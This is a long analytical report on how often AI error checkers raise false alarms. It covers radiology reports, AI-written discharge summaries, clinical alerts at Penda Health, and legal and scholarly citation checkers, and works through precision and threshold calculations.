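Cheaper reviewers might save a hospital money, but they may be worse at recognising false alarms. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people look for errors without a detector. Radiologists wrongly marked at most about 1% of error-free reports, while other doctors marked 13% and people without medical training marked 17%.

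### Why other radiology checkers look better

Two other evaluations from 2026 reported much better results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, another open model, on 200 reports from a hospital in Wenzhou, chosen so that half contained errors. Like Kim and colleagues' study, both used old reports, so no radiologist received a flag while writing one.

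The last column below estimates each program's precision if 1.4% of reports had errors, which is the share that Kim and colleagues' program found.

| | Reports with errors | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1.4% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, three passes | at least 1.4% | unknown | about 7.5% | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.6% | 99% | about 0.5% | about 72% |
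| Zhou and colleagues | 50%, by design | 83% | 3% | about 28% |

Zhou and colleagues' false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only 100 error-free reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so precision at 1.4% prevalence could be from 12% to 65%. They also used DeepSeek-R1 to help find errors for the answer key, which may have favoured that model. In a further test on 200 English reports, half with inserted errors, DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would give a precision of about 21% at 1.4% prevalence. Those reports came from the same database as Kim and colleagues' main sample, and the two results are fairly close.

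Wang and colleagues reported 90% precision on the Kunming reports, and the higher prevalence explains only a small part of the difference from 16%. Some of the rest may come from how the two studies defined an error. Wang and colleagues counted typing, numbering and punctuation mistakes as errors, while Kim and colleagues treated flags on typing mistakes as false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' results, precision was 100% for the category that included numbering and unit mistakes, but only 75% for contradictions between the findings and the conclusion.

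The model's results still need an independent test. Two senior radiologists labelled every report separately and then settled their differences. The model's F1 score against the final labels was 0.94, while the two radiologists' F1 score against each other before their discussion was only 0.79. Discussion can correct oversights, so a gap this large is possible, but it is a reason for caution. The model also did well at a second hospital, but that hospital belongs to the same medical university, and the same two radiologists labelled its reports.

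A test set in which every report contains an error can't measure false alarms. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into 1,024 reports and found that GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors. The study does show that some serious errors are easy to miss, since GPT-4.1 detected fewer than half of the physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain.

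Evidence from daily use is scarcer. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a commercial tool that checks reports for left-right confusion. Of the 898 reports it flagged, 64% were false alarms. The review also describes RadCLARE, a checker trained on 1.4 million Chinese reports. After hospital staff began using it, the rate of semantic errors fell to 0.85%, about a fifth of its earlier level, and satisfaction among radiologists was 95.7%. This suggests a checker can help in practice, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and neither figure measures how many false alarms the radiologists had to clear.

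### Discharge summaries written by AI

Ye, He and colleagues (2026) built CuraView, a detector for AI-written discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. CuraView turns the patient's records into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and other facts. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts, and a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters assigns one of four grades. E1 means the records explicitly support the sentence, E2 that they support it indirectly, E3 that they don't support it, and E4 that they contradict it.

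CuraView was tested on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. Another model had rewritten some of the sentences to include errors. CuraView found 90.9% of the contradictions with a precision of 76.5%. Two simpler methods, which did not use CuraView's graph or separate contradictions from missing support, had recalls of about 84% and 85% but precisions of 52% and 50%.

One of CuraView's false alarms was on a summary sentence that reworded "intravenous fluid replacement", a patient's treatment for dehydration, as "intravenous infusion". CuraView marked the sentence E3 because the procedure records did not list the treatment, although the discharge instructions implied it.

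CuraView's precision would probably be much lower on ordinary summaries, because natural errors are rarer. Ye and colleagues quote a hallucination rate from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), co-written by Dominic Pimenta of the scribe company Tortus AI. Clinicians in that study checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. CuraView's generator rewrites 40% of sentences by default. If 40% of the test sentences contained contradictions, the false positive rate was about 19%, and precision at 1.47% prevalence would be about 7%. If only 20% did, precision would be about 16%.

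Ye and colleagues also ran CuraView on summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, had written for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%), but no doctor checked the flags, so an unknown share were false alarms. It classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts. In the main test, its F1 score for detecting them was only 0.11, so the 29% is a poor guide to how often Meditron-7B makes things up.

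Detectors may also fail when they move from one branch of medicine to another. Lawal and colleagues tested RadFlag, which was designed for radiology, on AI answers about images of the digestive tract. Its AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across five models, so it was often worse than chance. A detector that used the models' hidden states scored 0.80 to 0.93, but it had been trained on questions from the same dataset. The test counted 44% to 77% of the answers as hallucinations, so even a poor detector could have had high precision.

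### Notes written by AI scribes

Vendors' figures for AI scribes provide more information about the notes than about the detectors. The 1.47% figure from the paper with a Tortus AI author is a prevalence. The study by Vachhani and colleagues, described earlier, is a vendor's own test and reports neither recall nor precision for its judge.

Some scribe errors would be hard to catch at any reasonable threshold. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) retells a case from the scribe audit. In a test consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The transcript mentions the splint, so a checker that looks for supporting passages could easily pass the sentence. Lowering the threshold enough to flag it would also flag many correct statements with similar support.

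A detector that checks the sentences in a note also can't find what the note leaves out. In the Tortus AI paper, omissions, at 3.45%, were more than twice as common as hallucinations. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that omissions are the harder problem, since a doctor can check a doubtful sentence against its source but has to read the whole record to notice a missing fact. All eight clinicians they interviewed raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions before the interviewer asked. A low threshold for flagging hallucinations could make omissions harder to catch if clearing false alarms takes time doctors would otherwise spend reading the record.

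### Recall first or precision first

Medical researchers disagree about whether missed errors or false alarms matter more. Wang and colleagues refer to a "clinical imperative of minimizing false negatives", because a missed error can harm a patient. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that too many false alarms destroy trust and lead doctors to ignore the flags. Doctors already override most drug alerts, often correctly. Ye and colleagues would put recall first when checking doses and precision first when reviewing documents, where doctors have little time.

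Two versions of CuraView show how higher recall can bring more false alarms. A version trained on unfiltered data had 75% recall and 87% precision for contradictions, while the final version had 91% recall and 77% precision. For every 100 contradictions in the test, the final version caught 16 more and raised 16 more false alarms. One extra false alarm per extra catch is a good trade-off in almost any hospital. But at 1.47% prevalence, with the same assumptions as before, each extra catch would bring between 17 and 45 extra false alarms. That might be acceptable for catching a wrong dose, but not for catching a clumsy phrase.

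A detector might give two sentences the same 30% chance of being wrong, one saying that a patient takes 325 mg of aspirin and the other saying "intravenous infusion" where the record says "fluid replacement". An operator who prioritizes recall might flag everything above 5%, so a doctor would have to review both sentences and would waste time on the wording. If the operator instead prioritizes precision and flags only what is above 50%, neither sentence is reviewed, which leaves a 30% chance that the dose is wrong.

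An operator who sets the threshold by severity would treat the two sentences differently. Under the earlier rule for review queues, a flag is worthwhile if the probability of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the average loss prevented by reviewing a real error. Suppose a review costs $5, the doctor recognises 80% of real errors, a wrong dose causes $2,000 of harm on average, and a misleading phrase like this one causes $10. The threshold is 5/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.3%, for the dose and 5/(0.8 × 10), or about 63%, for the phrase. At a 30% probability of error, the operator should flag only the dose.

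The 0.3% threshold is realistic only if doctors keep reading the flags. A flag just above it would be right about once in 320 times, and few doctors would keep checking such flags carefully. If they recognised only 10% of the real errors, the threshold for doses would rise to 2.5%. Counting every flagged error as prevented therefore overstates the argument for recall. Favouring precision also carries a risk, because a doctor who trusts a short list of flags may sign a summary with a wrong dose that the detector scored at 30% but did not flag.

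Setting thresholds by severity can't prevent every false alarm, since a harmless rewording may concern a dose. If "twice daily" in the record becomes "every 12 hours" in the summary, a detector that mistakes the change for an error would raise a false alarm in the category with the lowest threshold. Raising that threshold would let real errors through, so the remedy is a second check that recognises equivalent doses.

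Existing proposals often do not rank flags by harm. Ye and colleagues suggest showing contradictions (E4) at once and queuing unsupported statements (E3) for later. But under their definitions, a wrong admission date is a contradiction and an invented operation is only unsupported, so the doctor would see the less harmful error first. Wang and colleagues would send automatic alerts for factual errors detected with high confidence and ask radiologists to review the rest. They count a misnumbered conclusion as a factual error, but they count it as an interpretive error when a report describes a clear fracture line and then concludes that there is no definite fracture. This order suits the detector, which was more precise on factual errors, but it does not put the most dangerous errors first.

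Zhou and colleagues separated errors by clinical significance. In their 200-report test, DeepSeek-R1 found 80% of the significant errors and 91% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and a larger test showed no notable gap. But a hospital that looked only at the 83% average could miss a weakness on significant errors, so one that sets thresholds by severity should measure recall separately for each level.

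### Warnings in green, yellow and red

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has used alerts graded by severity with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, raises the same question of when to interrupt as a hallucination detector does, but it checks a clinician's decisions as well as the text of the notes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The later version runs in the background during every visit and sends the notes to an OpenAI model at key points. OpenAI describes three responses: a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up for a safety-critical issue that the clinician must view before continuing.

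With this design, a false yellow alert costs a glance, while a false red one stops the clinician's work. A pop-up is worth its extra cost only if enough additional clinicians act on it when it is right. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is real, *d* the extra cost of a pop-up compared with a bell, *g* the increase in the chance that the clinician acts on a correct warning, and *L* the harm avoided. The pop-up is better when

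*p* > *d* / (*gL*)

Suppose a pop-up costs $1 more in time and raises the chance of action from 30% to 80%. If the harm is $1,000, the pop-up is the better choice when the probability is above 0.2%. If the harm is $10, the probability must be above 20%. Clinicians would learn to click through frequent false pop-ups, which would reduce *g* and raise both thresholds.

The results in the clinics are mixed. iAfrica reports that in the 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the model, ran that study themselves. Two patients died during it, and reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Clinicians can still ignore a warning after a forced pop-up makes them look at it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician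 decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians in a later trial were also free to reject the advice.

That trial, which Michigan Public (2026) describes, randomly assigned clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and covered nearly 10,000 patient visits. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, although documentation and treatment planning improved. With roughly 100 failures in each group, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

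Neither study compared graded alerts with ungraded ones, so neither can show whether the colours helped. Results for whole visits also combine the benefit of correct alerts with the harm of false ones. A trial of the design would have to give some clinicians the three colours and others a single kind of alert, use the same model for both groups, and record which alerts were correct.

### Rules and disclosure

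The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 530 AI programs for radiology. Yi and colleagues explain that it mostly used procedures designed for "locked" software, which does not change after approval. The operating point of a checker built on a language model can change when someone edits the prompt or replaces the model, as the switch from o3 to o4-mini showed. The FDA has a procedure that lets makers agree on planned changes in advance, but it covers few cleared devices, and Yi and colleagues note that it wasn't designed for generative AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured before approval, or before the last update, still applies.

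Published studies often omit information a hospital would need to check such a rate. Yi and colleagues cite an audit of 246 studies of language models in radiology, of which only 27.6% reported the exact model version. Without the version, another hospital can't tell whether it is testing the same detector.

Hospitals can also report problems after they install a system. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to errors that involve AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network will probably receive more reports of missed errors than of false alarms, because a doctor who dismisses a false alarm has no injured patient to report. If regulators and vendors learn mainly from these reports, they may lower alarm thresholds without seeing the burden of extra false alarms on doctors.

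Hospitals could collect the missing figures at little expense. In Kim and colleagues' interface, the reviewer accepts or rejects each flag with one click. A hospital that saved these clicks could publish a running estimate of precision at its own threshold. If it also labelled the flags by severity, it could report precision for each level. Estimating recall would still require reviewing a sample of unflagged reports.

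## False alarms in checking legal and scholarly citations

Citation checkers can look up cited court cases and papers in large databases, which hold most of them. But the databases have gaps and people write the same reference in different ways, so the checkers raise many false alarms. A false alarm about a citation can do more damage than one about a radiology report, because it can suggest that the author submitted an invented source rather than made a slip.

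Courts and publishers have good reason to check citations. Courts have found AI hallucinations in more than 1,600 cases worldwide, according to *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe. The company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and *HALLMARK* reports that 53 of them contained fabricated citations that had passed peer review.

### How a citation checker works

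A checker first extracts each reference from the text. A reference to an American case has the parties' names and a number such as "829 F.3d 478", which gives the volume, the series of law reports and the first page. A reference to a paper has a title, authors, a year and often a DOI, a permanent identifier.

The program then looks up the reference in one or more databases and compares the fields with the record it finds. It has to compare both the name and the number, because the number may belong to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Even the big commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same number, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*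 (2026).

Strict name matching causes false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test in which CiteCheck AI caught the fake citations but also rejected some real ones because of their style. In an example from a reprint of the review on Xira, the program marked a real case as invalid because one version of its name had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the other had "United States Department of Justice". It rated the two names 71.7% similar. The reviewer didn't mind, and preferred a tool that errs on the side of caution.

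A looser comparison would have passed this case but would also pass more fake citations. In *HALLMARK*'s tests, titles that differed from a real paper's by only a word or two were among the hardest errors to detect.

Some checkers also read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. RealityCheck, a tool from the legal software company BriefCatch, does this as a separate step. It first compares volumes, courts and case names with legal databases without using AI, and only then uses a language model to analyse the text (Above the Law, *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs*, 2026). The separation is useful because a failed look-up and a doubtful interpretation are very different grounds for a flag. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, points out that a successful look-up shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

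### When "not found" becomes "fake"

A look-up can fail for at least three reasons: the source may not exist, the database may lack it, or the reference may contain a typing error. A checker that reports only "valid" or "invalid" doesn't show which reason applies. According to Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, LawDroid's program compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and colours each case as valid or invalid. When a real case is missing from the database, the opposing lawyer may read "invalid" as "does not exist" and tell the judge that the citation was fabricated.

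If a checker flags every citation it cannot find in a database, even a small gap in the database can make most of the flags wrong. Suppose 2% of citations are invented and the database lacks 5% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 citations, the checker would flag 20 invented ones and 49 real ones, so 71% of the flagged citations would be real. If the database lacked only 0.5% of real citations, that share would be about 20%.

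Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that simple tools can produce false positives when checking scholarly references, because authors write references in many different ways and often leave out the DOI (*Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references*, 2026).

### A benchmark made from court briefs

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested how well language models check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were likely to have written them, and inserted errors into half. They changed citation numbers to ones that match no case, swapped in the names of other cases, changed page numbers, replaced words in quotations and altered statements of what a court had decided. They also added 300 statements by language models about court decisions,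 all but 42 of which were wrong.

With this seeded design, the researchers know where the errors are without searching for them, but the mix of errors is artificial. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than in a typical brief.

Five models checked 390 of the passages. In one version of the test, each model gave its verdict directly, and in the other it worked as an agent that could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps.

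| Model | Precision, direct | Recall, direct | Precision, agent | Recall, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 63.1% | 47.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.1% | 38.7% | 27.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.5% | 33.9% | 24.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 45.5% | 20.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 35.5% | 15.1% | 47.1% |

Searching raised every model's recall, but it raised precision for only two of the five. Even GPT-5's flags were wrong more often than right. If the test passages had the same mix of errors as the whole benchmark, GPT-5 caught about 275 errors and raised about 300 false alarms on a set with about 1,000 correct citations. That is a false positive rate of very roughly 30%. If 2% of citations were wrong, only about 5% of its flags would be right at the same rates.

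GPT-5's recall varied greatly by type of error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the agent found every non-existent citation and 97% of the mismatched names, but only 18% of the wrong page numbers. The perfect score probably slightly overstates the agent's ability to catch invented citations, because the researchers made theirs from implausible volume and page numbers, while chatbots tend to invent plausible ones.

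The test passages included 129 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up failed to find. Qwen3.5 flagged 66% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 24%. Weaker models seemed to treat a missing record as evidence of fabrication. GPT-5 usually searched elsewhere and confirmed 24 of the citations that way. It left 60 undecided, which is reasonable when the evidence is inconclusive.

Better databases would still leave most of the false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 31 of the 129 citations, about a tenth of its estimated 300 false alarms. For Qwen3.5 the share is about a sixth. Many of the others probably came from quotations and statements of law that the models misjudged. A few may have been real errors, because the agent also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' own authors had made. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of 276. Under the benchmark's labels, flagging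 such a mistake would normally count as a false alarm.

### Who can look up a case

American court opinions are public, but no free service has all of them. The official federal system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial providers can bill up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free but incomplete. It also lacks the official page numbers, so the agent missed most of the wrong page numbers in citations.

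People who represent themselves in court are the most likely to draft with a chatbot. They account for about 60% of the American cases in a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, according to UNC Law Library. They are also the least likely to have Westlaw or Lexis, so if a free checker flags a real case in their brief, they may have no affordable way to find out that the flag is wrong. A law firm with a Westlaw subscription can usually check in a minute.

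Free databases may also become less reliable for checking citations as chatbots cite more obscure cases. In the Princeton team's experiments, the typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. A failed search there is much stronger evidence that a case is invented than a failed search in a less complete database. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so free checking software cannot use it.

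### How often checkers reject real papers

*HALLMARK* is a similar test for scholarly references. It checks only the details of a reference, not whether the source supports a claim. Its main collection has 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, and nearly all the genuine ones come from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest cover 14 types of error, from a DOI that leads nowhere to a wholly invented paper.

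The researchers compared 13 independent checkers: twelve language models without search tools and a program that only tests whether a DOI works. False positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The table shows some of these results, along with results for versions that used look-ups and for a two-stage system the researchers built. The last column shows the precision each system would have if 2% of references were hallucinated.

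| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOI test only | 22% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with look-ups | 97% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with look-ups | 99% | 43.1% | 4% |
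| Two-stage system with Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 35% |

No independent checker would have a precision above about 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches that figure by flagging few references, and it misses more than half of the hallucinated ones. Opus 4.7 finds nearly twice as many hallucinated references but would raise about 150 false alarms per 1,000 references. The smaller open models are cheaper to run but don't help, because they flagged more than 95% of all entries, real or not.

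Access to databases made false alarms more common. In runs from the same month, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of genuine references without look-ups and 43.1% with them. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Suppose three databases each lack 10% of real papers, independently of each other. About 27% of real papers are then missing from at least one database, but only 0.1% are missing from all three. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends flagging a reference only when every database lacks the paper or when a record contradicts the reference, and having a person check when only one database lacks it. This rule would not work quite as well as the arithmetic suggests, because the gaps overlap and an obscure workshop paper may be missing from every database.

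Most of the models also wrongly flagged many recent papers. On 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89%. Many of the papers appeared after these models had finished training. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have later training data, wrongly flagged only 7% and 12%. They may have memorized the papers, in which case they would probably wrongly flag many of next year's. Search only partly solves this, because databases take time to add new papers. Telling a model its cutoff date reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

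A measured false positive rate can also go out of date within months. Opus 4.7's rate on the main test was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same prompt and model name. A conference that used the May figure to plan its reviewers' workload would have had to clear about twice as many false alarms as expected. In a separate experiment with four models, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

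The two-stage system did far better. Its first stage, a program called bibtex-updater, looks up each reference and labels it "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". A language model with search tools then checks only the uncertain ones. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones.

This result is probably too optimistic, because the same researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and its checks partly match the errors in the test. They describe the result as an upper bound. On a second set of references, the false positive rate was about two points higher. The design still makes sense because most references never reach the model, which tends to flag references as suspect.

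The CiteAudit project found a similar pattern in references from published papers. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine references (48%), GPTZero's commercial checker flagged 1,358 (47%), and CiteAudit's own system flagged 100 (3.5%) while catching all 467 fakes. CiteAudit's developers built both the system and the test, so the same caution applies.

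The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. A reference that lists the wrong conference for a real paper is inaccurate, but the source is not invented. When *HALLMARK* counted flags on such references as false alarms, bibtex-updater alone did better than the two-stage system.

### Screening at two conferences

False alarms add up over a paper's references as they do over a long answer. At a false positive rate of 3.7% per reference, about 78% of papers with 40 genuine references would receive at least one flag if the errors were independent. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026. If each had 40 genuine references, about 15,000 would be flagged, so no conference could reject papers based on such flags alone.

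ICLR checked references in its submissions against several bibliographic databases and a web search, looking for documents that did not exist or had badly wrong details. The organisers admit that their system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a reference if the submission's authors had translated a non-English title into English. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee groups of submissions, therefore reviewed the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people saw each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references without further review, but gave authors a way to appeal.

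Appeals suit this kind of error particularly well. When a translated title causes the false alarm, the author can send the original, and anyone can confirm it in a minute. But ICLR's account does not give the number of false alarms or successful appeals, so other conferences cannot use it to estimate their own workload.

The computational linguistics conference ACL ran its check later, on the final versions of papers already accepted for 2026. Software flagged possible problems, and programme chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that the references did not exist. ACL then rejected more than 100 accepted papers. It acknowledged in its statement that some authors might already have made travel plans, and did not mention an appeal. In a later update, after a meeting with ACL's executive, the organisers left the rejections in place and said the affected papers had to go through the normal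 resubmission process.

A mistaken rejection does more harm at that stage than at submission, because the author loses an acceptance and has less time to prove the reference is real. ACL could have limited this harm by running the same check earlier, or by asking each author for a copy of the cited source before deciding.

The preprint server arXiv now penalises authors for hallucinated references. Tay thinks the policy mainly targets fabricated references rather than minor errors such as a slightly wrong year. If software flags both in the same way, moderators have to separate them.

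### What lawyers and courts use

Lawyers can now choose from many citation checkers. Black's survey covers Clearbrief, BriefCatch, LawDroid and smaller tools such as CaseRead and GroundTruth, but gives no error rates. The legal software company Filevine released an anti-hallucination tool in September 2026 (Legal Tech Monitor, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, 2026). Black advises lawyers to find out which databases a tool uses. They should also ask how many correct citations it flags.

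Georgia Tech announced a free, open-source checker, Mellea-LRC, in October 2026. It extracts the cases cited in a filing, confirms that each exists and judges whether it supports the text. A framework from IBM makes the language model retry until its output meets rules written in code, which guards against malformed answers, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports a test on 26 court filings, which took about eight minutes each, but gives no recall or false positive rate. All 26 filings contained falsified citations, so the test could not measure how often the checker flags an entirely correct filing. The team has released its test data, which others could use to count false alarms on the correct citations.

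Judges' offices also check citations. In a statement quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, Judge Wingate said that every draft opinion in his chambers normally goes through several reviews, including cite-checking software. A clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity for one order, and the court issued it before those reviews. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could also screen documents when people file them. At the error rates in their benchmark, clerks would have to dismiss many false alarms unless the software used a full database and flagged only non-existent cases and mismatched names.

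Westlaw and Lexis label court decisions that discuss suspect citations. Westlaw's notice calls the citations "unverified" and adds that AI tools likely generated them. Lexis describes them as unverifiable and possibly invalid, without mentioning AI. The Lexis wording is closer to what a failed look-up can show.

### Accusations over real citations

Documented cases of a court punishing someone for correctly citing a real case are hard to find. Above the Law's *Latest GPT 'Fake Case' Kerfuffle Brings New, More Exciting Ways For AI* describes what is probably the nearest example, a Virginia dispute in which the opposing side and the court treated two cases cited in a brief as apparently non-existent. The lawyer, Thad Guyer, replied that both were real but miscited. The brief had cited one of them, a 2016 Massachusetts decision, as a 2017 decision from Virginia. Guyer had relied on AI tools,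 and the brief also contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. There was good reason to flag the citations, but it was wrong to conclude that the cases did not exist.

Some accusations that lawyers used AI have been false or unproven. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a New Jersey court spent months investigating whether AI had produced the incorrect citations in a brief. Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination, It's Lazy Editing Of A Human Paralegal* (2026) reports that the errors were human. CloudLex's *Law Firm Pushes Back on AI Accusations After Court Flags Faulty Citations* reports that in a Georgia case, a lawyer for Bank of America denied under oath that ChatGPT was the source of a set of faulty citations.

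A citation checker can't settle disputes over who or what caused an error, because it can only show that the citation is wrong. EDRM's *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* describes another case, *Quandel v. Hunt*, in which the court let the party correct its citation and found no need to decide whether AI was responsible. This seems right, since an incorrect citation misleads a judge just as much if a person wrote it.

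A law firm caught with hallucinated citations also remains under suspicion afterward. One large firm had already been caught when an opponent accused it again. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes the new citations as arguably wrong, which may mean only debatable, and notes that opponents now have a reason to raise the possibility of hallucination whether or not it occurred.

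Published records can't show how common false accusations are. The best-known database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers cases where a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. If a lawyer answers an accusation by emailing a copy of the real decision, the matter may end there and leave no record.

Accusations are likely to increase because judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to report their opponents' fake citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to such lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. Lawyers who fear this criticism have a reason to report every citation that a checker flags, including real ones missing from its database.

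Writing first to the lawyers who filed the brief is an easy way to avoid a false accusation. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which a defendant's lawyers found false citations in a co-defendant's brief. They sent the co-defendant's lawyers the details, asked for a correction, and told the court only after those lawyers did nothing. The court eventually entered default judgment against the co-defendant, which lost the case without a trial, and allowed the lawyers who gave the warning to seek their fees. If the warning had been wrong, the co-defendant's lawyers could have replied with the real cases, and nobody's reputation would have suffered.

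### What a fake case costs and what an accusation costs

A fake case that reaches a judge can decide a dispute. In Georgia, a wife appealed a trial court's order against her, arguing that it relied on two fictitious cases. Her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In California, the retired judge Michael Wilner initially believed the fake citations in a brief and almost included them in an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).

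Citations to non-existent decisions also waste the opposing side's time. In a Canadian case in Charlotin's database, a business owner without a lawyer spent time researching submissions that cited such decisions, and the tribunal awarded the business 500 Canadian dollars.

For the person accused, the cost rises at each stage. A private query takes minutes to answer. A public order to explain oneself can harm a lawyer's reputation even if the explanation is good. The penalties for a confirmed finding can be severe:

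- Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 to $1,000 per hallucinated citation, as ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports.
- In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four fake cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).
- After a court found five hallucinated citations in two motions by one firm, the firm hired another, whose 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*).

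### Thresholds for a private check and for a sanction

Before filing, a lawyer should check almost every citation that a detector flags. Suppose opening a flagged case takes three minutes at $300 an hour, or $15, and the lawyer recognises 95% of fakes. Suppose also that a fake that reaches the court costs $5,000, the amount of one sanction in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. By the earlier rule for review queues, the check is worthwhile if the chance of a fake is above 15/(0.95 × 5,000), or about 0.3%.

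If 2% of the citations in a draft are fake, every one of them is above this threshold before any software has run. A checker saves work by clearing citations. With the recall and false positive rate that Opus 4.7 had on scholarly papers, it would flag about 169 of 1,000 citations. The 831 others would have about a 0.2% chance of being fake, just below the threshold. The lawyer would open 169 cases instead of 1,000, and would hardly mind that 151 of the flags were false. (A lawyer has other reasons to read the cases in a brief, such as making sure that they support the argument.)

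Researchers can use checkers in the same way. Lechowicz's *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era* describes a personal tool whose false alarms only Lechowicz sees. It often verifies most of a bibliography automatically, which leaves more time for the references it can't confirm, and it has also caught several typing errors.

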